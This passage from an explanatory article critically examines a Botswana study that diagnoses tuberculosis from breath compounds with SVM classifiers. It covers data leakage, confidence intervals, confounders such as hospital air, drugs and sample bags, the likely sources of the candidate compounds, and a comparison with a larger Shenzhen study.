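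One simple set of weights is the sum of the patients' samples minus the sum of the controls' samples, divided by 1,867. Each training sample's own contribution to the weights gives it a score of about +1 for a patient or −1 for a control, and the other 86 samples shift that score by about 0.2. Small corrections to the weights bring every score to exactly +1 or −1, the edges of the strip, so all 87 samples are support vectors. A new sample contributed nothing to the weights, so it scores about 0, give or take 0.2, and is equally likely to be labelled a patient or a control.

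Real features rise and fall together, which lowers the number of support vectors. Two combinations of features accounted for 90% of the variation in the 2025 data, so the number could be much lower if the group did not rescale its features. SVM programs list their support vectors, so the group could report the count.

The noise lowers accuracy less when more features carry a signal. If the average of one feature differs by 3 standard deviations between two equal groups, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify 93% of new people correctly. Adding 1,866 features of pure noise and training a linear SVM on 87 samples would reduce that to about 68%, because each noise feature gets a small weight by chance and the small errors add up. With ten useful features instead of one, the SVM's accuracy would be above 99%.

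A linear SVM therefore copes well with noise when many features point to the same diagnosis, but it would miss a single faint compound. This fits Mpolokang and colleagues' argument that a diagnosis should rest on a combination of compounds, but it fits less well with the hope that skipping the filtering would help detect faint signals.

### The same person in training and testing

The 2025 set of 80 samples came from 41 people, who gave breath on up to three consecutive days. Sampling people more than once is good practice because breath varies from day to day and a single bag may be faulty. But it risks data leakage, in which information about the test samples reaches the model during training.

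Suppose one TB patient works at a petrol station and exhales traces of fuel every morning. Her Monday sample is in the training set and her Tuesday sample is in the test set. The program associates fuel with TB and labels the Tuesday sample correctly. It would also diagnose TB in a healthy colleague, but the study includes no such colleague, so the test doesn't reveal the error.

Breath does seem to carry personal patterns of this kind. *The exhaled breath pattern as a potential method for biometrics identification* (Paleczek, Grochala and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to recognise people by their breath. In one, researchers took about 18 samples each from 11 people over nine working days, and the samples clustered by person. In another, researchers used an electronic nose to measure children's breath at repeated visits. The intra-class correlation, the share of variation that comes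 from lasting differences between people, was 0.55 in healthy children and 0.66 in children with asthma.

Paleczek and colleagues also describe a leak of this type. A team collected 120 samples from ten people, trained classifiers on 119 of them and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every sample. Nearly all the classifiers identified the person with 100% accuracy. The reviewers attribute the perfect score to the protocol, in which the three samples from each visit came from the same bag. The Botswana group's repeated samples came from different mornings, so they should resemble each other less.

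Even so, the effect could be large. In a hypothetical study, 40 people give two breath samples each, and the samples contain no information about TB. A nearest-neighbour program always finds a person's other sample if it is available. The researchers split the 80 samples at random into five parts for cross-validation. For 81% of test samples, on average, the same person's other sample is in the training data, and the program copies its label, which is correct. For the remaining 19%, it copies another person's label and is right about a third of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 87%, even though it cannot detect TB.

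Linear SVMs are vulnerable too. In the pure-noise table, a sample from someone outside the training set scored about 0, give or take 0.2. If the SVM had trained on one of a person's two samples, and the two had a correlation of 0.55, as in the healthy children, the other would score about 0.55 on the correct side, which is nearly always enough to label it correctly.

Splitting the data by person, so that all of someone's samples are in either training or testing, prevents this problem. Physics World does not report how the group split the data, which is the most serious gap in its account. If the group split it by sample, a good part of the 93% may come from recognising individuals.

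### How much luck the sample size allows

If the 93% means 81 correct out of 87, the true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. One standard way to find it, the Wilson method, is to look for every value p that satisfies

|0.931 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/87)

The square root is the typical chance error of a score when the true accuracy is p. At the lower limit, p = 0.858, the typical error is 0.037. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.073, and adding this to 0.858 gives 0.931. The upper limit is 0.968, so the interval runs from 86% to 97%.

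This calculation treats the 87 results as independent. If a program misreads one of a person's samples, it will probably misread the other as well, so two samples from one person give less information than samples from two people. With two samples per person and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, 87 samples give as much information as 58 independent ones. If the two results always agree, the 87 samples give only as much information as one sample from each person, and there were probably around 45 people.

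| Case | Independent results | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 87 samples tested, errors independent | 87 | 86–97% |
| All 87 tested, errors within a person correlated at 0.5 | 58 | 84–97% |
| All 87 tested, a person's results always agree | 45 | 82–98% |
| One test set, 25 of 27 correct | 27 | 77–98% |
| One test set, 14 of 15 correct | 15 | 70–99% |

The last two rows would also widen if the test set included several samples from the same person.

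The intervals for each disease are wider still, and they matter more to a doctor. The 2025 study had 11 patients with MDR-TB, too few to give a narrow interval with any algorithm. If a classifier identified all of them, the interval for its sensitivity would still start at 74%. If it missed one, the interval would run from 62% to 98%.

Still, always answering "control" would be right only about 44% of the time, far below every interval in the table, so luck alone cannot produce 93%. Unless leakage explains most of the score, something in the bags differed between the groups.

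### Hospitals, diets and drugs

In 2025, the MDR-TB patients were in hospital and the other TB patients were outpatients in different towns. Mpolokang and colleagues do not specify where the controls gave their samples. This design has several confounders, which are factors other than the disease that differ between the groups and could explain the result.

Ward air is the most obvious source of breath differences other than TB itself. Patients in an isolation ward constantly inhale traces of disinfectant, cleaning products and plastic, and they exhale some of them. *Breathomics*, a study of 30 people with lung cancer and 30 healthy controls, lists indoor air, smoking and consumer products among the possible sources of breath peaks. Its own groups show how easily such differences arise, since 13 of the patients smoked but only five of the controls did. Mpolokang and colleagues give no figures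 for smoking, but they report an average age of 34 in the active TB group and 32 in the MDR-TB group, so age is unlikely to explain how a program separates those two.

The effect of diet is harder to judge. Sampling before breakfast removes most traces of the last meal, but one night without food does not remove the effects of weeks on a different diet. The MDR-TB patients were in hospital, with controlled diets and little exercise. A controlled diet reduces random variation among these patients and also makes them less like everyone else, and both effects help a classifier tell the groups apart.

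TB drugs may be the hardest confounder to remove. Patients with MDR-TB take different medicines from other TB patients, and the controls presumably took no TB medicine. Sampling breath before the morning dose helps with isoniazid and rifampicin, which mostly leave the blood within a day, but helps little with bedaquiline, a common MDR-TB drug that stays in the body for months. TB drugs also alter liver enzymes and gut bacteria, both of which affect the compounds in breath.

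A program could therefore tell MDR-TB from other TB by detecting which drugs a patient is taking. It would then be very accurate in patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, but it would not work in people who have not started treatment, who are the ones who need the test.

The untested controls are a smaller problem for the 93% figure. If one or two of them had undetected TB and the program detected it, its correct result would be counted as an error, making the reported accuracy too low. Mpolokang and colleagues assume that latent infection barely changes the breath, because the bacteria are inactive and people feel well. They offer no measurements to support this and say the question needs more research.

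The group's 2025 PCA plot suggests that chemicals in the ward air were not the main signal. If they had dominated the measurements, the MDR-TB patients should have stood apart from both other groups, but some overlapped with the controls. An SVM with 1,867 features could still rely on a hospital chemical whose effect was too small to show in the plot.

### Transport and bags

Even identical breath might have produced different measurements, because the samples travelled different distances to the laboratory in Palapye. By road, the clinics in Serowe are less than an hour away, the isolation ward in Francistown is roughly 160 km away and the one in Gaborone is roughly 270 km away. Some compounds leak out of a plastic bag or stick to its walls, and the plastic releases others. Cold storage and same-day analysis limit these changes but do not make them equal across samples, since a bag from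 Gaborone must have spent hours longer in transit than one from a clinic in Palapye.

Tedlar was a sensible choice of material. For *Systematic comparison of methods for offline breath sampling* (2025), researchers filled Tedlar and multi-layer foil bags with very pure nitrogen, so any compounds they detected had to come from the equipment. They found more than three times as many compounds with the foil bags as with the Tedlar bags. Tedlar did contribute phenol and N,N-dimethylacetamide, two of its known contaminants.

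How much a bag releases also depends on its history. *Breath Analysis for Early Detection of Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma*, a study of a cancer of the lung's lining, reports a test of ten Tedlar bags in which background levels of phenol, N,N-dimethylacetamide and carbon disulphide fell sharply after use. The researchers then flushed every bag three times with clean air, heated it to 50 °C and flushed it again before taking a sample. Mpolokang and colleagues describe no such cleaning. If one group breathed into new bags and another into used ones, chemicals from the bags could help to distinguish the groups.

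In 2025, the group removed compounds that came from the bags and contaminants found in blank runs, but it is unclear whether it did the same with the 2026 data. Physics World describes the features as going directly into the algorithms, and the 2026 table has 470 more features than the 2025 table but only seven more samples. The extra features could be contaminants of the kind the group removed in 2025, or the group may have defined a feature differently.

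Phenol leaves this type of column just before decane, so it probably falls inside the 10-to-30-minute window that the group found most informative. Removing it would still not solve the problem of ward air, because a blank run without breath contains contaminants from the laboratory, not from a hospital 270 km away.

The instrument may also have introduced differences. Eighty runs of 50 minutes take 67 hours, so one machine could hardly have analysed every sample on the day it was collected within a single three-day period. Each site probably had its own three-day period. Readings drift over weeks as fibres wear out and columns age, so if the group measured samples from one diagnosis weeks before those from another, a classifier can use the drift to tell the diagnoses apart.

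### Checks that would help

According to Physics World, the researchers stress that larger validation trials are necessary. Including more people would narrow the confidence intervals, but it would not remove the confounders if the new MDR-TB patients were again in hospital and the new controls at home, because the results would still mix the effects of disease and setting.

The group could run several checks on its existing data. The first is to repeat the cross-validation with all of each person's samples in the same fold. If accuracy stays near 93%, leakage between a person's samples did not cause the high figure.

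A test with shuffled labels would show whether the procedure produces high scores even when the labels are random. The researchers would reassign the diagnoses at random and rerun the entire analysis, perhaps 1,000 times. They should shuffle by person, so that both samples from one participant get the same false label. If the original split was by sample, one person's samples could be in both the training and test sets, and a program that recognises individuals would still score well, exposing the leak. If the researchers shuffled the 87 labels separately, one person's samples would often have different labels, so recognising the person would no longer help and the leak would go unnoticed. Neither version can detect confounders such as the hospital, because shuffling also breaks their link with the diagnosis.

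To check whether the classifier relies on chemicals from the hospital rather than the disease, the group could train it without any of the Francistown patients and then test whether it recognises their MDR-TB. Success would rule out chemicals peculiar to the Gaborone ward, but not a disinfectant or drug that both hospitals use. The group could also test whether a program can tell Palapye patients from Serowe patients with the same diagnosis. If it can, the place or the handling of the bags affects the samples.

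Checking the effect of room air requires new measurements. *Profiles of Volatile Biomarkers Detect Tuberculosis from Skin* looked for TB in the compounds that skin gives off. In South Africa, the researchers analysed 262 samples of room air alongside samples from 89 TB patients and 90 people without TB. They took another 193 room samples in India. Toluene was one of the compounds that differed between people with and without TB in both countries. It is also common in paint and petrol, so a comparison with room air is essential.

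*Optimized breath analysis* describes a way to make that comparison for breath. Its researchers pair each breath sample with a background sample and count a compound as coming from the breath only if statistical tests show that it stands out from the background. This can shorten the list considerably. Paleczek and colleagues cite a project that used a similar procedure from the company Owlstone Medical and confirmed 148 compounds as coming from breath. The Botswana group detected about 825 compounds per sample. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but many of the 825 may not have come from the breath.

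Background samples help less with chemicals that a patient has absorbed over several days. In the mesothelioma study, everyone waited in the same room for at least ten minutes before giving a sample. This evens out differences in the air in people's lungs, but not in the chemicals stored in their body fat.

To deal with stored chemicals, drugs and transport together, the group would have to recruit all participants at the same clinics and sample them before their first dose of TB medicine. The bags would come from one batch and travel together, and the laboratory would analyse them in random order without knowing the diagnoses. The labels would come from GeneXpert and culture results obtained afterwards. Nobody would know who had MDR-TB at the time of sampling, so neither the ward nor the prescription could reveal it.

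## Laboratory evidence on where the compounds come from

Mpolokang and colleagues (2025) named eight compounds that helped to separate their groups. Four are alkanes, simple hydrocarbons found in petrol and paraffin: decane, tridecane, 4-methyloctane and 4-methyldodecane. The others are o-cymene, β-pinene, an alcohol called 2-butyl-1-octanol, and 1-methyl-4-(1-propynyl)benzene, the proposed marker for MDR-TB. Each could come from the bacteria, from the patient's inflamed tissue, or from the air, food and products around the patient. Laboratory work can help to identify the source, because researchers can grow the bacteria without a patient or infect an animal on a known date.

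### How firm the eight names are

Mpolokang and colleagues write that none of the compounds occurred in controls, but they also report tridecane in a few controls. They may have meant only o-cymene and the MDR-TB marker, the two compounds they consider new to TB research. Average tridecane levels were highest in MDR-TB, lower in other TB and lowest in controls, so a test for tridecane would have to measure the amount, not just detect it. A test for o-cymene would miss the roughly three quarters of patients who lacked it.

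Some of the names are also uncertain. The group reports comparing only tridecane with a pure sample. The library match scores were 89 out of 100 for o-cymene and 83 for the MDR-TB marker, and the group's cut-off was 80. Cymene has three forms, which differ only in where two side groups sit on a benzene ring. They break into nearly the same fragments and leave this type of column within seconds of each other, so the peak could be p-cymene, the most common form. The MDR-TB marker has the same formula, C₁₀H₁₀, as methylindene and dihydronaphthalene, which also break into similar fragments.

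The group counts β-pinene among six compounds that earlier TB studies had reported. Its table of those studies lists α-pinene, which has a double bond in a different place, but not β-pinene. Five of the six compounds had therefore been reported under the same name.

### Growing the bacteria without a patient

In 2007, Phillips, Cataneo and colleagues trapped the gas above cultures of TB bacteria and analysed it by GC-MS (*Volatile biomarkers of pulmonary tuberculosis in the breath*). They consistently found 130 compounds, and p-cymene was among the six most abundant. Mpolokang and colleagues, who mislabel p-cymene as m-cymene, take its similarity to o-cymene as a sign that the two have the same source.

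Both the bacteria and the nutrient medium in a culture bottle can give off compounds, so Nawrath, Mgode and colleagues analysed sterile medium alongside their cultures in *The volatiles of pathogenic and nonpathogenic mycobacteria and related bacteria* (2012). Many of the peaks came from the medium. The bacteria gave off mostly ring-shaped compounds such as methyl benzoate and methyl nicotinate. The researchers' list included neither p-cymene nor any of the eight Botswana compounds. They would probably have recognised decane and tridecane, since they used straight-chain alkanes to calibrate their retention times.

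The same bacteria also gave off different compounds when grown on different food. One strain produced methyl p-anisate in six of seven cultures on a solid medium, but in none of the broth cultures that used a similar recipe. Most of the solid cultures produced little before they were about 18 days old. The food available in a lung is different again, so a compound missing from every culture could still come from the bacteria.

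### From culture to breath in macaques

*Identification of Mycobacterium tuberculosis using volatile biomarkers in culture and exhaled breath* (Mellors, 2018) reports a search of infected animals' breath for compounds found in TB cultures. The researchers first compared sterile broth with broth in which TB bacteria had grown for two or seven days. Seventy-six features distinguished the two, but only five did so on both days and in the pooled data. The researchers then infected nine macaques with the same strain and compared each animal's breath before infection with its breath one to two months later.

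The researchers detected 37 of the 76 culture features in the macaques' breath. The best subset, with 13 features, had an AUC of 0.87 for separating samples taken before infection from those taken after. This is fairly good evidence that some of the signal comes from the bacteria, because the researchers had picked the 13 without looking at the breath data. A set of 38 features picked from the breath samples reached an AUC of 0.98, but this is probably too high because the researchers tested the features on the same samples they used to choose them.

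Only two compounds were on both lists. One of them, 4-(1,1-dimethylpropyl)phenol, is an active ingredient in some disinfectants, which a laboratory that infects animals with dangerous germs is likely to use. The experiment had no uninfected macaques sampled over the same months, so a change in the building's air or in the instrument could look like an effect of infection.

A compound can come from the bacteria and still be useless for diagnosis. Heptanal, for example, helped to distinguish cultures from sterile broth, but every macaque exhaled it both before and after infection.

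None of the eight Botswana compounds is among the 24 Mellors names. The closest are α-pinene and 1-propynylbenzene, which is the proposed MDR-TB marker without its methyl group. Both came from the culture comparison, and neither differed significantly in the macaques' breath. But most of the features the researchers selected are unnamed, so some of the eight could be among them.

### Tridecane in drug-resistant bacteria

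Mpolokang and colleagues found that tridecane was highest in MDR-TB, and they cite Loots's 2014 study, *An Altered Mycobacterium tuberculosis Metabolome Induced by katG Mutations*, for this finding. Loots compared two isoniazid-resistant strains with their ordinary parent strain, using eight cultures of each. He freeze-dried the bacteria and extracted their contents with solvents, so he measured compounds inside the cells, not in the gas above them.

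The ordinary strain contained 0.47 micrograms of tridecane per milligram of sample, compared with 1.98 and 0.78 in the resistant strains. The increase to 0.78 is small compared with the variation between cultures. The 0.78 figure is also identical to the published value for a different compound, 2-methyltridecane, which may be a copying error. Decane differed more clearly, with 0.24 in the ordinary strain and 2.07 and 1.47 in the resistant strains.

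Loots attributes the increase to the way these bacteria resist isoniazid. The drug harms them only after their enzyme catalase-peroxidase activates it. A mutation in the gene *katG* stops the activation, but it also removes some of the protection the enzyme gives the bacteria against reactive oxygen. Loots suggests that the mutants cope by taking up more alkanes from their surroundings and turning them into fatty acids for energy.

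If that is right, the resistant bacteria consume tridecane, and a patient who carries them might exhale less of it. The study also concerns isoniazid, whereas the Botswana patients were diagnosed with MDR-TB using GeneXpert, which tests only for rifampicin resistance. The study is therefore weak evidence that resistant bacteria caused the higher tridecane levels in Botswana. Hospital air or more severe disease could explain those levels equally well.

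### A conversion that nobody has tested

Mpolokang and colleagues also hypothesize that drug-resistant bacteria turn o-cymene into 1-methyl-4-(1-propynyl)benzene, because the two molecules have similar structures and mutations for drug resistance may alter the bacteria's metabolism. They say this hypothesis needs further work.

The bacteria are unlikely to turn o-cymene into the MDR-TB marker because of the chemical changes required. They would have to move one of the two side groups, which are next to each other on the ring in o-cymene but on opposite sides in the marker. They would also have to rebuild o-cymene's branched three-carbon chain as a straight one and remove four hydrogen atoms. The paper's drawing leaves out the first step and shows a product with neighbouring side groups, which is a different compound from the one the group reports.

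The patient data also don't suggest that resistant bacteria convert o-cymene into the other compound. If they did, o-cymene should be rarer in MDR-TB, but it occurred in three of 11 MDR-TB patients and three of 12 others. A laboratory could test the idea directly by feeding resistant and ordinary strains o-cymene made with heavy carbon atoms and checking whether the heavy carbon appears in the other compound.

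### Alkanes from damaged cell membranes

Alkanes can also come from the patient. Immune cells attack bacteria with reactive oxygen, which also damages the surrounding tissue. This is called oxidative stress. The reactive oxygen removes a hydrogen atom from a fatty acid in a cell membrane, usually next to a double bond. Oxygen from the tissue then attaches at the damaged spot and forms an unstable peroxide. When the peroxide breaks apart, it can split the fatty acid. The loose end picks up a hydrogen atom and becomes a small alkane, which passes into the blood and out through the lungs.

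Any illness that inflames the body can set off this reaction. Phillips and colleagues analysed the breath of 42 people in hospital with suspected TB and 59 healthy controls. All the hospital patients had raised markers of oxidative stress, including the 19 whose cultures were negative. In *Research hotspots and frontiers of application of mass spectrometry breath test*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe a study that identified two other alkanes, octane and 3-methylheptane, as markers of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a sudden failure of the lungs. The researchers in that study also suspected that damaged fats were a source.

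This explanation is only partly convincing for the Botswana alkanes. The length of the alkane depends on where the fatty acid breaks, and the best-known products are ethane, with two carbons, and pentane, with five. Common human fatty acids have at most about eight carbons beyond their last double bond, too few to yield decane (ten carbons) or tridecane (thirteen) this way. 4-Methyloctane is short enough, but it is branched, and most human fatty acids are unbranched. Mellors cites earlier work linking similar branched alkanes to oxidative stress, so other routes may exist.

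### Fuel, herbs and cough remedies

All four alkanes are typical of paraffin and diesel, and many households in southern Africa cook with paraffin. Thyme, oregano and cumin contain p-cymene. Pine resin, turpentine and some cleaning products contain β-pinene. Cosmetics and lubricants can contain 2-butyl-1-octanol. Eucalyptus oil, an ingredient of many chest rubs and cough sweets, contains both p-cymene and pinenes. Someone who has coughed for weeks is more likely than a healthy volunteer to use these remedies, and this difference could produce the pattern the group reports for o-cymene.

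The review *Breath Tests in Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine* lists 1,3-isobenzofurandione among the compounds raised in all of Phillips and colleagues' hospital patients. This compound, better known as phthalic anhydride, is a raw material for plastics, which gives another reason to suspect the surroundings as a source.

The best evidence against such sources concerns decane and 4-methyloctane. *Breath can discriminate tuberculosis from other lower respiratory illness in children* (Bobak, Kang and colleagues, 2021) reports on children sampled in a Cape Town hospital before they started TB treatment. The researchers kept only compounds whose levels differed between breath and room air. Both alkanes were among the four compounds that best separated ten children with confirmed TB from ten with other lung infections, and the researchers confirmed their identity using pure samples. Ward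 air and TB drugs are therefore unlikely explanations, although paraffin fumes inhaled at home remain possible. The evidence is thin because the study included so few children, and decane alone did not differ significantly between the groups.

A compound that comes from outside the body can still help detect TB. In *Profiles of Volatile Biomarkers Detect Tuberculosis from Skin*, people without TB gave off about as much toluene as the room air contained, while TB patients gave off more. The liver normally breaks toluene down, so illness may change how fast the body clears it. A test could use such a compound only where everyone inhales roughly the same amount.

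### Gas above sputum

Sputum comes directly from the infected lung, so it is less affected by room air than breath is. Ochoa, Browse and Hill (2026), in *Investigation of sputum volatiles to classify active tuberculosis*, analysed the gas above stored sputum from 100 South Africans with symptoms, 50 of whom had TB. Their model used 14 features and reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.92, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 86%. Of the 50 controls, 40 had a positive blood test for TB infection, so the model was detecting more than infection. The TB patients were relatively easy to detect, since all had enough bacteria in their sputum for a positive smear.

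The researchers had chosen the 14 features using all 100 samples, which tends to inflate the score. To check for this, they repeated the whole selection ten times, leaving out a tenth of the samples each time. The AUC stayed between 0.88 and 0.94, but the ten rounds produced 51 different features. Only 14 of them appeared in at least six rounds, and only five of those 14 were on the original list. The difference between the groups therefore looks real, but which compounds are chosen depends heavily on which patients are in the sample.

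African giant pouched rats can also be trained to smell TB in sputum. Ochoa and colleagues cite results from APOPO, an organisation that trains them, in which the rats had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.4% over 53,181 samples. Neither the rats' results nor the model's can show whether the smell comes from the bacteria or the patient, because sputum also contains mucus, immune cells and other microbes.

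Two aldehydes showed the largest increase in TB. Earlier studies had found one, 3-methylbutanal, in both cultures and patients' breath. Ochoa and colleagues count the other, benzeneacetaldehyde, as new to TB research, but Nawrath and colleagues had found it in one culture of TB bacteria under another name, phenylacetaldehyde. Ochoa and colleagues say that 12 of the 14 features had not been reported before in TB breath or cultures. If so, none of those 12 is among the eight Botswana compounds.

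### Which compounds recur

In its table, the Botswana group attributes tridecane and 4-methyldodecane to *Breath biomarkers of active pulmonary tuberculosis* (2010), a study of 226 patients with symptoms in the United States, the Philippines and Britain. The table below combines these attributions with the laboratory results. It shows where researchers reported each compound as a possible marker or bacterial product, but not always whether TB raised or lowered the compound's level.

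| Compound | Breath | Bacteria, culture or sputum |
|---|---|---|
| Decane | Mpolokang and colleagues; Bobak and colleagues | Loots |
| Tridecane | Mpolokang and colleagues; *Breath biomarkers of active pulmonary tuberculosis* | Loots |
| 4-Methyloctane | Mpolokang and colleagues; Bobak and colleagues | None |
| 4-Methyldodecane | Mpolokang and colleagues; *Breath biomarkers of active pulmonary tuberculosis* | None |
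| 2-Butyl-1-octanol | Mpolokang and colleagues; Phillips and colleagues | None |
| β-Pinene | Mpolokang and colleagues | None; α-pinene in Mellors |
| o-Cymene | Mpolokang and colleagues | None; p-cymene in Phillips and colleagues |
| 1-Methyl-4-(1-propynyl)benzene | Mpolokang and colleagues | None; 1-propynylbenzene in Mellors |
| 1-Methylnaphthalene | Phillips and colleagues | Phillips and colleagues |
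| 1,4-Dimethylcyclohexane | Phillips and colleagues | Phillips and colleagues |
| Phenylacetaldehyde | None | Nawrath and colleagues; Ochoa and colleagues |

Decane and tridecane have the widest support, but they are also common in fuel and indoor air. A compound present in nearly every sample has many chances to differ between two small groups, so some repeated findings are expected even without a link to TB.

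Neither of the two compounds that Phillips and colleagues found in both cultures and breath was a useful marker in the macaque experiment. 1-Methylnaphthalene was in every breath and culture sample but did not distinguish infected animals or TB cultures from controls, and 1,4-dimethylcyclohexane was not in any sample.

Across studies, broad chemical families recur more often than single compounds. Phillips, Basa-Dalay and colleagues (2012), in *Point-of-care breath test for biomarkers of active pulmonary tuberculosis*, again point to alkanes and to derivatives of benzene and naphthalene. Much of what evaporates from fuel also belongs to these families, so the agreement is weak evidence that the compounds come from the bacteria. The review *Breath Analysis in Disease Diagnosis* suggests that the lists of compounds conflict because TB bacteria grow slowly and may release very little, and because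 the patient's body may alter what they release before it reaches the breath.

### 4-Methyloctane and lung cancer

Even a compound that TB reliably raises may not distinguish TB from other diseases. Researchers have also reported 4-methyloctane in asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and lung cancer. Mpolokang and colleagues measured an average peak area for the compound of about 3.6 million in lung cancer patients, compared with 1.6 million in TB patients. Any cut-off low enough to detect most of the TB patients would also flag most of the cancer patients.

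The group therefore argues for using the whole profile of compounds. Suppose that TB raises 4-methyloctane and tridecane, while lung cancer raises 4-methyloctane and a third compound. Measuring all three compounds could then distinguish the two diseases, which measuring 4-methyloctane alone could not do.

A classifier can learn how TB and lung cancer differ only if its training data include both diseases. The 2026 data contained TB patients and healthy controls, so an SVM trained on them could give 4-methyloctane a positive weight because healthy people exhale less of it. A lung cancer patient, with more than twice the average level found in TB patients, would then score even further towards TB. The group already has breath measurements from lung cancer patients and could run them through the 2026 classifier to see how many it labels as TB.

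## Studies comparing known patients with chosen controls

The Botswana group recruited people already diagnosed with TB and, separately, healthy people, then trained a program to tell the two groups' breath apart. Many breath studies of TB work this way. Methodologists call this a two-gate design because patients and controls enter the study by different criteria, typically a positive TB test for one group and good health for the other. In a one-gate study, everyone enters for the same reason, such as a long-lasting cough, before anyone knows who has TB.

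### Why researchers start this way

The two-gate design saves much work. If 10% of people who come to a clinic with a cough have TB, researchers have to sample about 500 of them to find 50 patients. With a two-gate design, they can recruit 50 from a hospital's list of diagnosed patients in a few weeks and add as many controls as they like. The design also helps researchers rule out poor tests early. A test that cannot distinguish people with obvious TB from healthy volunteers is unlikely to work in a clinic, so researchers can drop it before running a larger study.

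A success is harder to interpret. Suppose a breath test responds to lung inflammation from any cause. It flags 90% of people with TB, 90% of people with other lung infections and 5% of healthy people. In a study with healthy controls, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. In a clinic where half of the people without TB have another lung infection and the rest are healthy, the same test wrongly flags 47.5% of them, so its specificity drops to 52.5%.

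The choice of patients can also make a test look more accurate than it is. A confirmed diagnosis usually means that the patient's sputum contained enough bacteria for Xpert or culture to detect, but a breath test would be most useful for people whom sputum tests miss. A study has spectrum bias if it includes people who clearly have or clearly don't have tuberculosis and leaves out the doubtful cases. Adão‐Araújo and colleagues suspect that this bias inflated many of the results in their review, where several studies had drawn patients and controls from different populations.

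### Shenzhen: 1,405 people and a one-minute measurement

The largest study in that review comes from a TB hospital in Shenzhen, China. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A cross-sectional study*, collected breath from 518 adults with TB confirmed by Xpert or culture and from 887 controls. Of the controls, 810 were healthy people with a clear chest scan and no respiratory symptoms. Only 77 had another lung disease, either a non-TB infection or a chronic illness.

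Participants avoided food, alcohol and smoking for an hour, then rinsed their mouths with purified water and exhaled fully into a plastic bag. The researchers collected all the samples in the same environment, so one of the doubts about the Botswana study does not apply here. They analysed the samples within 24 hours.

Breath flows from the bag into their mass spectrometer without passing through a chromatography column. Inside, an ultraviolet lamp emits photons of 10.6 electronvolts, enough to knock an electron out of most VOCs but usually not enough to break them apart, unlike the 70-electronvolt beam in the Botswana instrument. Most compounds therefore produce one main signal, at the mass of the whole molecule.

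The instrument then weighs the charged molecules by timing them. An electric field gives each one the same energy, so the light ones fly faster. The flight time is

t = L × √(m / 2qU)

where L is the length of the path, m the mass, q the charge and U the voltage. A molecule of 2-butanone, with a mass of 72, takes about 11% longer than acetone, with a mass of 58. The machine repeats the measurement 25,000 times a second and adds up the results for a minute. From breath to diagnosis takes about five minutes, compared with at least half an hour for GC-MS.

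The drawback of this speed is that compounds of equal mass arrive together. The machine therefore cannot tell apart the three forms of cymene, which all weigh 134 units, or α-pinene and β-pinene, which both weigh 136.

#### Five algorithms, and a different winner

Fu and colleagues divided the mass range from 20 to 320 into steps of 0.2, which gave 1,500 features. Before training, they dropped every feature that did not differ significantly between patients and controls. They set aside a random 30% of the participants as a test set and split the other 975 into training and validation groups 100 times.

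The five algorithms are a decision tree, a random forest, an SVM, logistic regression and XGBoost. Logistic regression, like a linear SVM, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees, but it grows them one after another, building each new tree to reduce the errors that remain. The table shows averages over the 100 rounds.

| Algorithm | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test AUC |
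|---|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 91.5% | 92.2% | 0.970 |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 91.6% | 0.970 |
| Decision tree | 85.2% | 84.3% | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 80.8% | 82.9% | 0.877 |
| SVM | 77.6% | 78.4% | 0.765 |

The SVM came last here but first in Botswana. Part of the reason may be technical, because its sensitivity varied by about 20 percentage points from round to round, which can happen when features are on very different scales or the program stops before finding the best boundary. The Shenzhen study also had far more participants. With nearly 700 people in each training group, a forest can learn that one signal matters only when another is low, which no flat boundary can express. Botswana's 87 samples are too few to learn such rules reliably. The SVM's win there is therefore poor evidence that it suits breath data in general.

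XGBoost did slightly better in validation, but the researchers chose a random forest as their final model after seeing that it scored higher on the test set. The resulting bias is small, since the final model's 92.6% is only one percentage point above the average for the random forests.

#### Healthy people and people with other lung diseases

In the test set, the final model correctly classified 144 of the 157 TB patients (sensitivity 91.7%) and 254 of the 273 controls (specificity 93.0%), with an AUC of 0.975. No participant was in both the training and the test data, and the test set was large enough to give narrow confidence intervals.

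These figures mostly measure how well the model distinguishes people with TB from healthy people. In the test set, it correctly ruled out TB in 93.5% of the 248 healthy controls and in 22 of the 25 people with other lung diseases (88%; 95% Wilson confidence interval 70% to 96%). Fu and colleagues also report 91.2% accuracy for telling TB from other lung diseases. But 157 of the 182 people in that comparison had TB, so a program that diagnosed TB in everyone would have been 86% accurate.

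The model had little opportunity to learn to distinguish tuberculosis from other lung diseases, because only 52 of the 614 controls in its development data had a lung disease. Fu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage and call for further tests on such patients.

Two other results are more reassuring. Some patients had started TB treatment, all within the previous two weeks. If the model had been detecting the drugs, it should have done better on these patients, but it detected TB in 89% of them and 93% of the untreated patients. The TB patients were also older than the controls, with a median age of 32 against 28 in the test set, but the results were similar for people under and over 30.

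It is less clear which chemicals the model detects. Eleven signals, with masses from 53 to 72 units, appeared in more than 90 of the 100 rounds. The researchers think some of them come from isoprene, acetone and 2-butanone. All eight Botswana compounds are heavier, between 128 and 186 units, so they would normally appear elsewhere in the spectrum. Isoprene and acetone are in everyone's breath, and acetone rises when people eat too little and burn fat, as many TB patients do. No single signal had an AUC above 0.75, but the eleven together reached 0.905.

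Fu and colleagues have since collected breath from about 60 TB patients in South Africa to track their recovery during treatment, according to *AI tools poised to transform global TB detection* (SciDev.Net, 2025). Researchers in such a study can compare each patient with the same patient a few weeks earlier, so they do not need to find a suitable control group, but the drugs change over the same weeks as the disease.

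### Controls who have another illness

Ill controls make a study more realistic only if their illness could be mistaken for TB. *Preliminary investigation of human exhaled breath for tuberculosis diagnosis* (Beccaria, Mellors and colleagues, 2018) compared 14 TB patients in Haiti with 20 women who had sexually transmitted infections and no TB symptoms. It concludes that breath can distinguish TB from "other pathologies". But a pelvic infection has little effect on the lungs, so for a breath test these women were close to healthy controls. The groups also differed in sex, since three of the TB patients were men.

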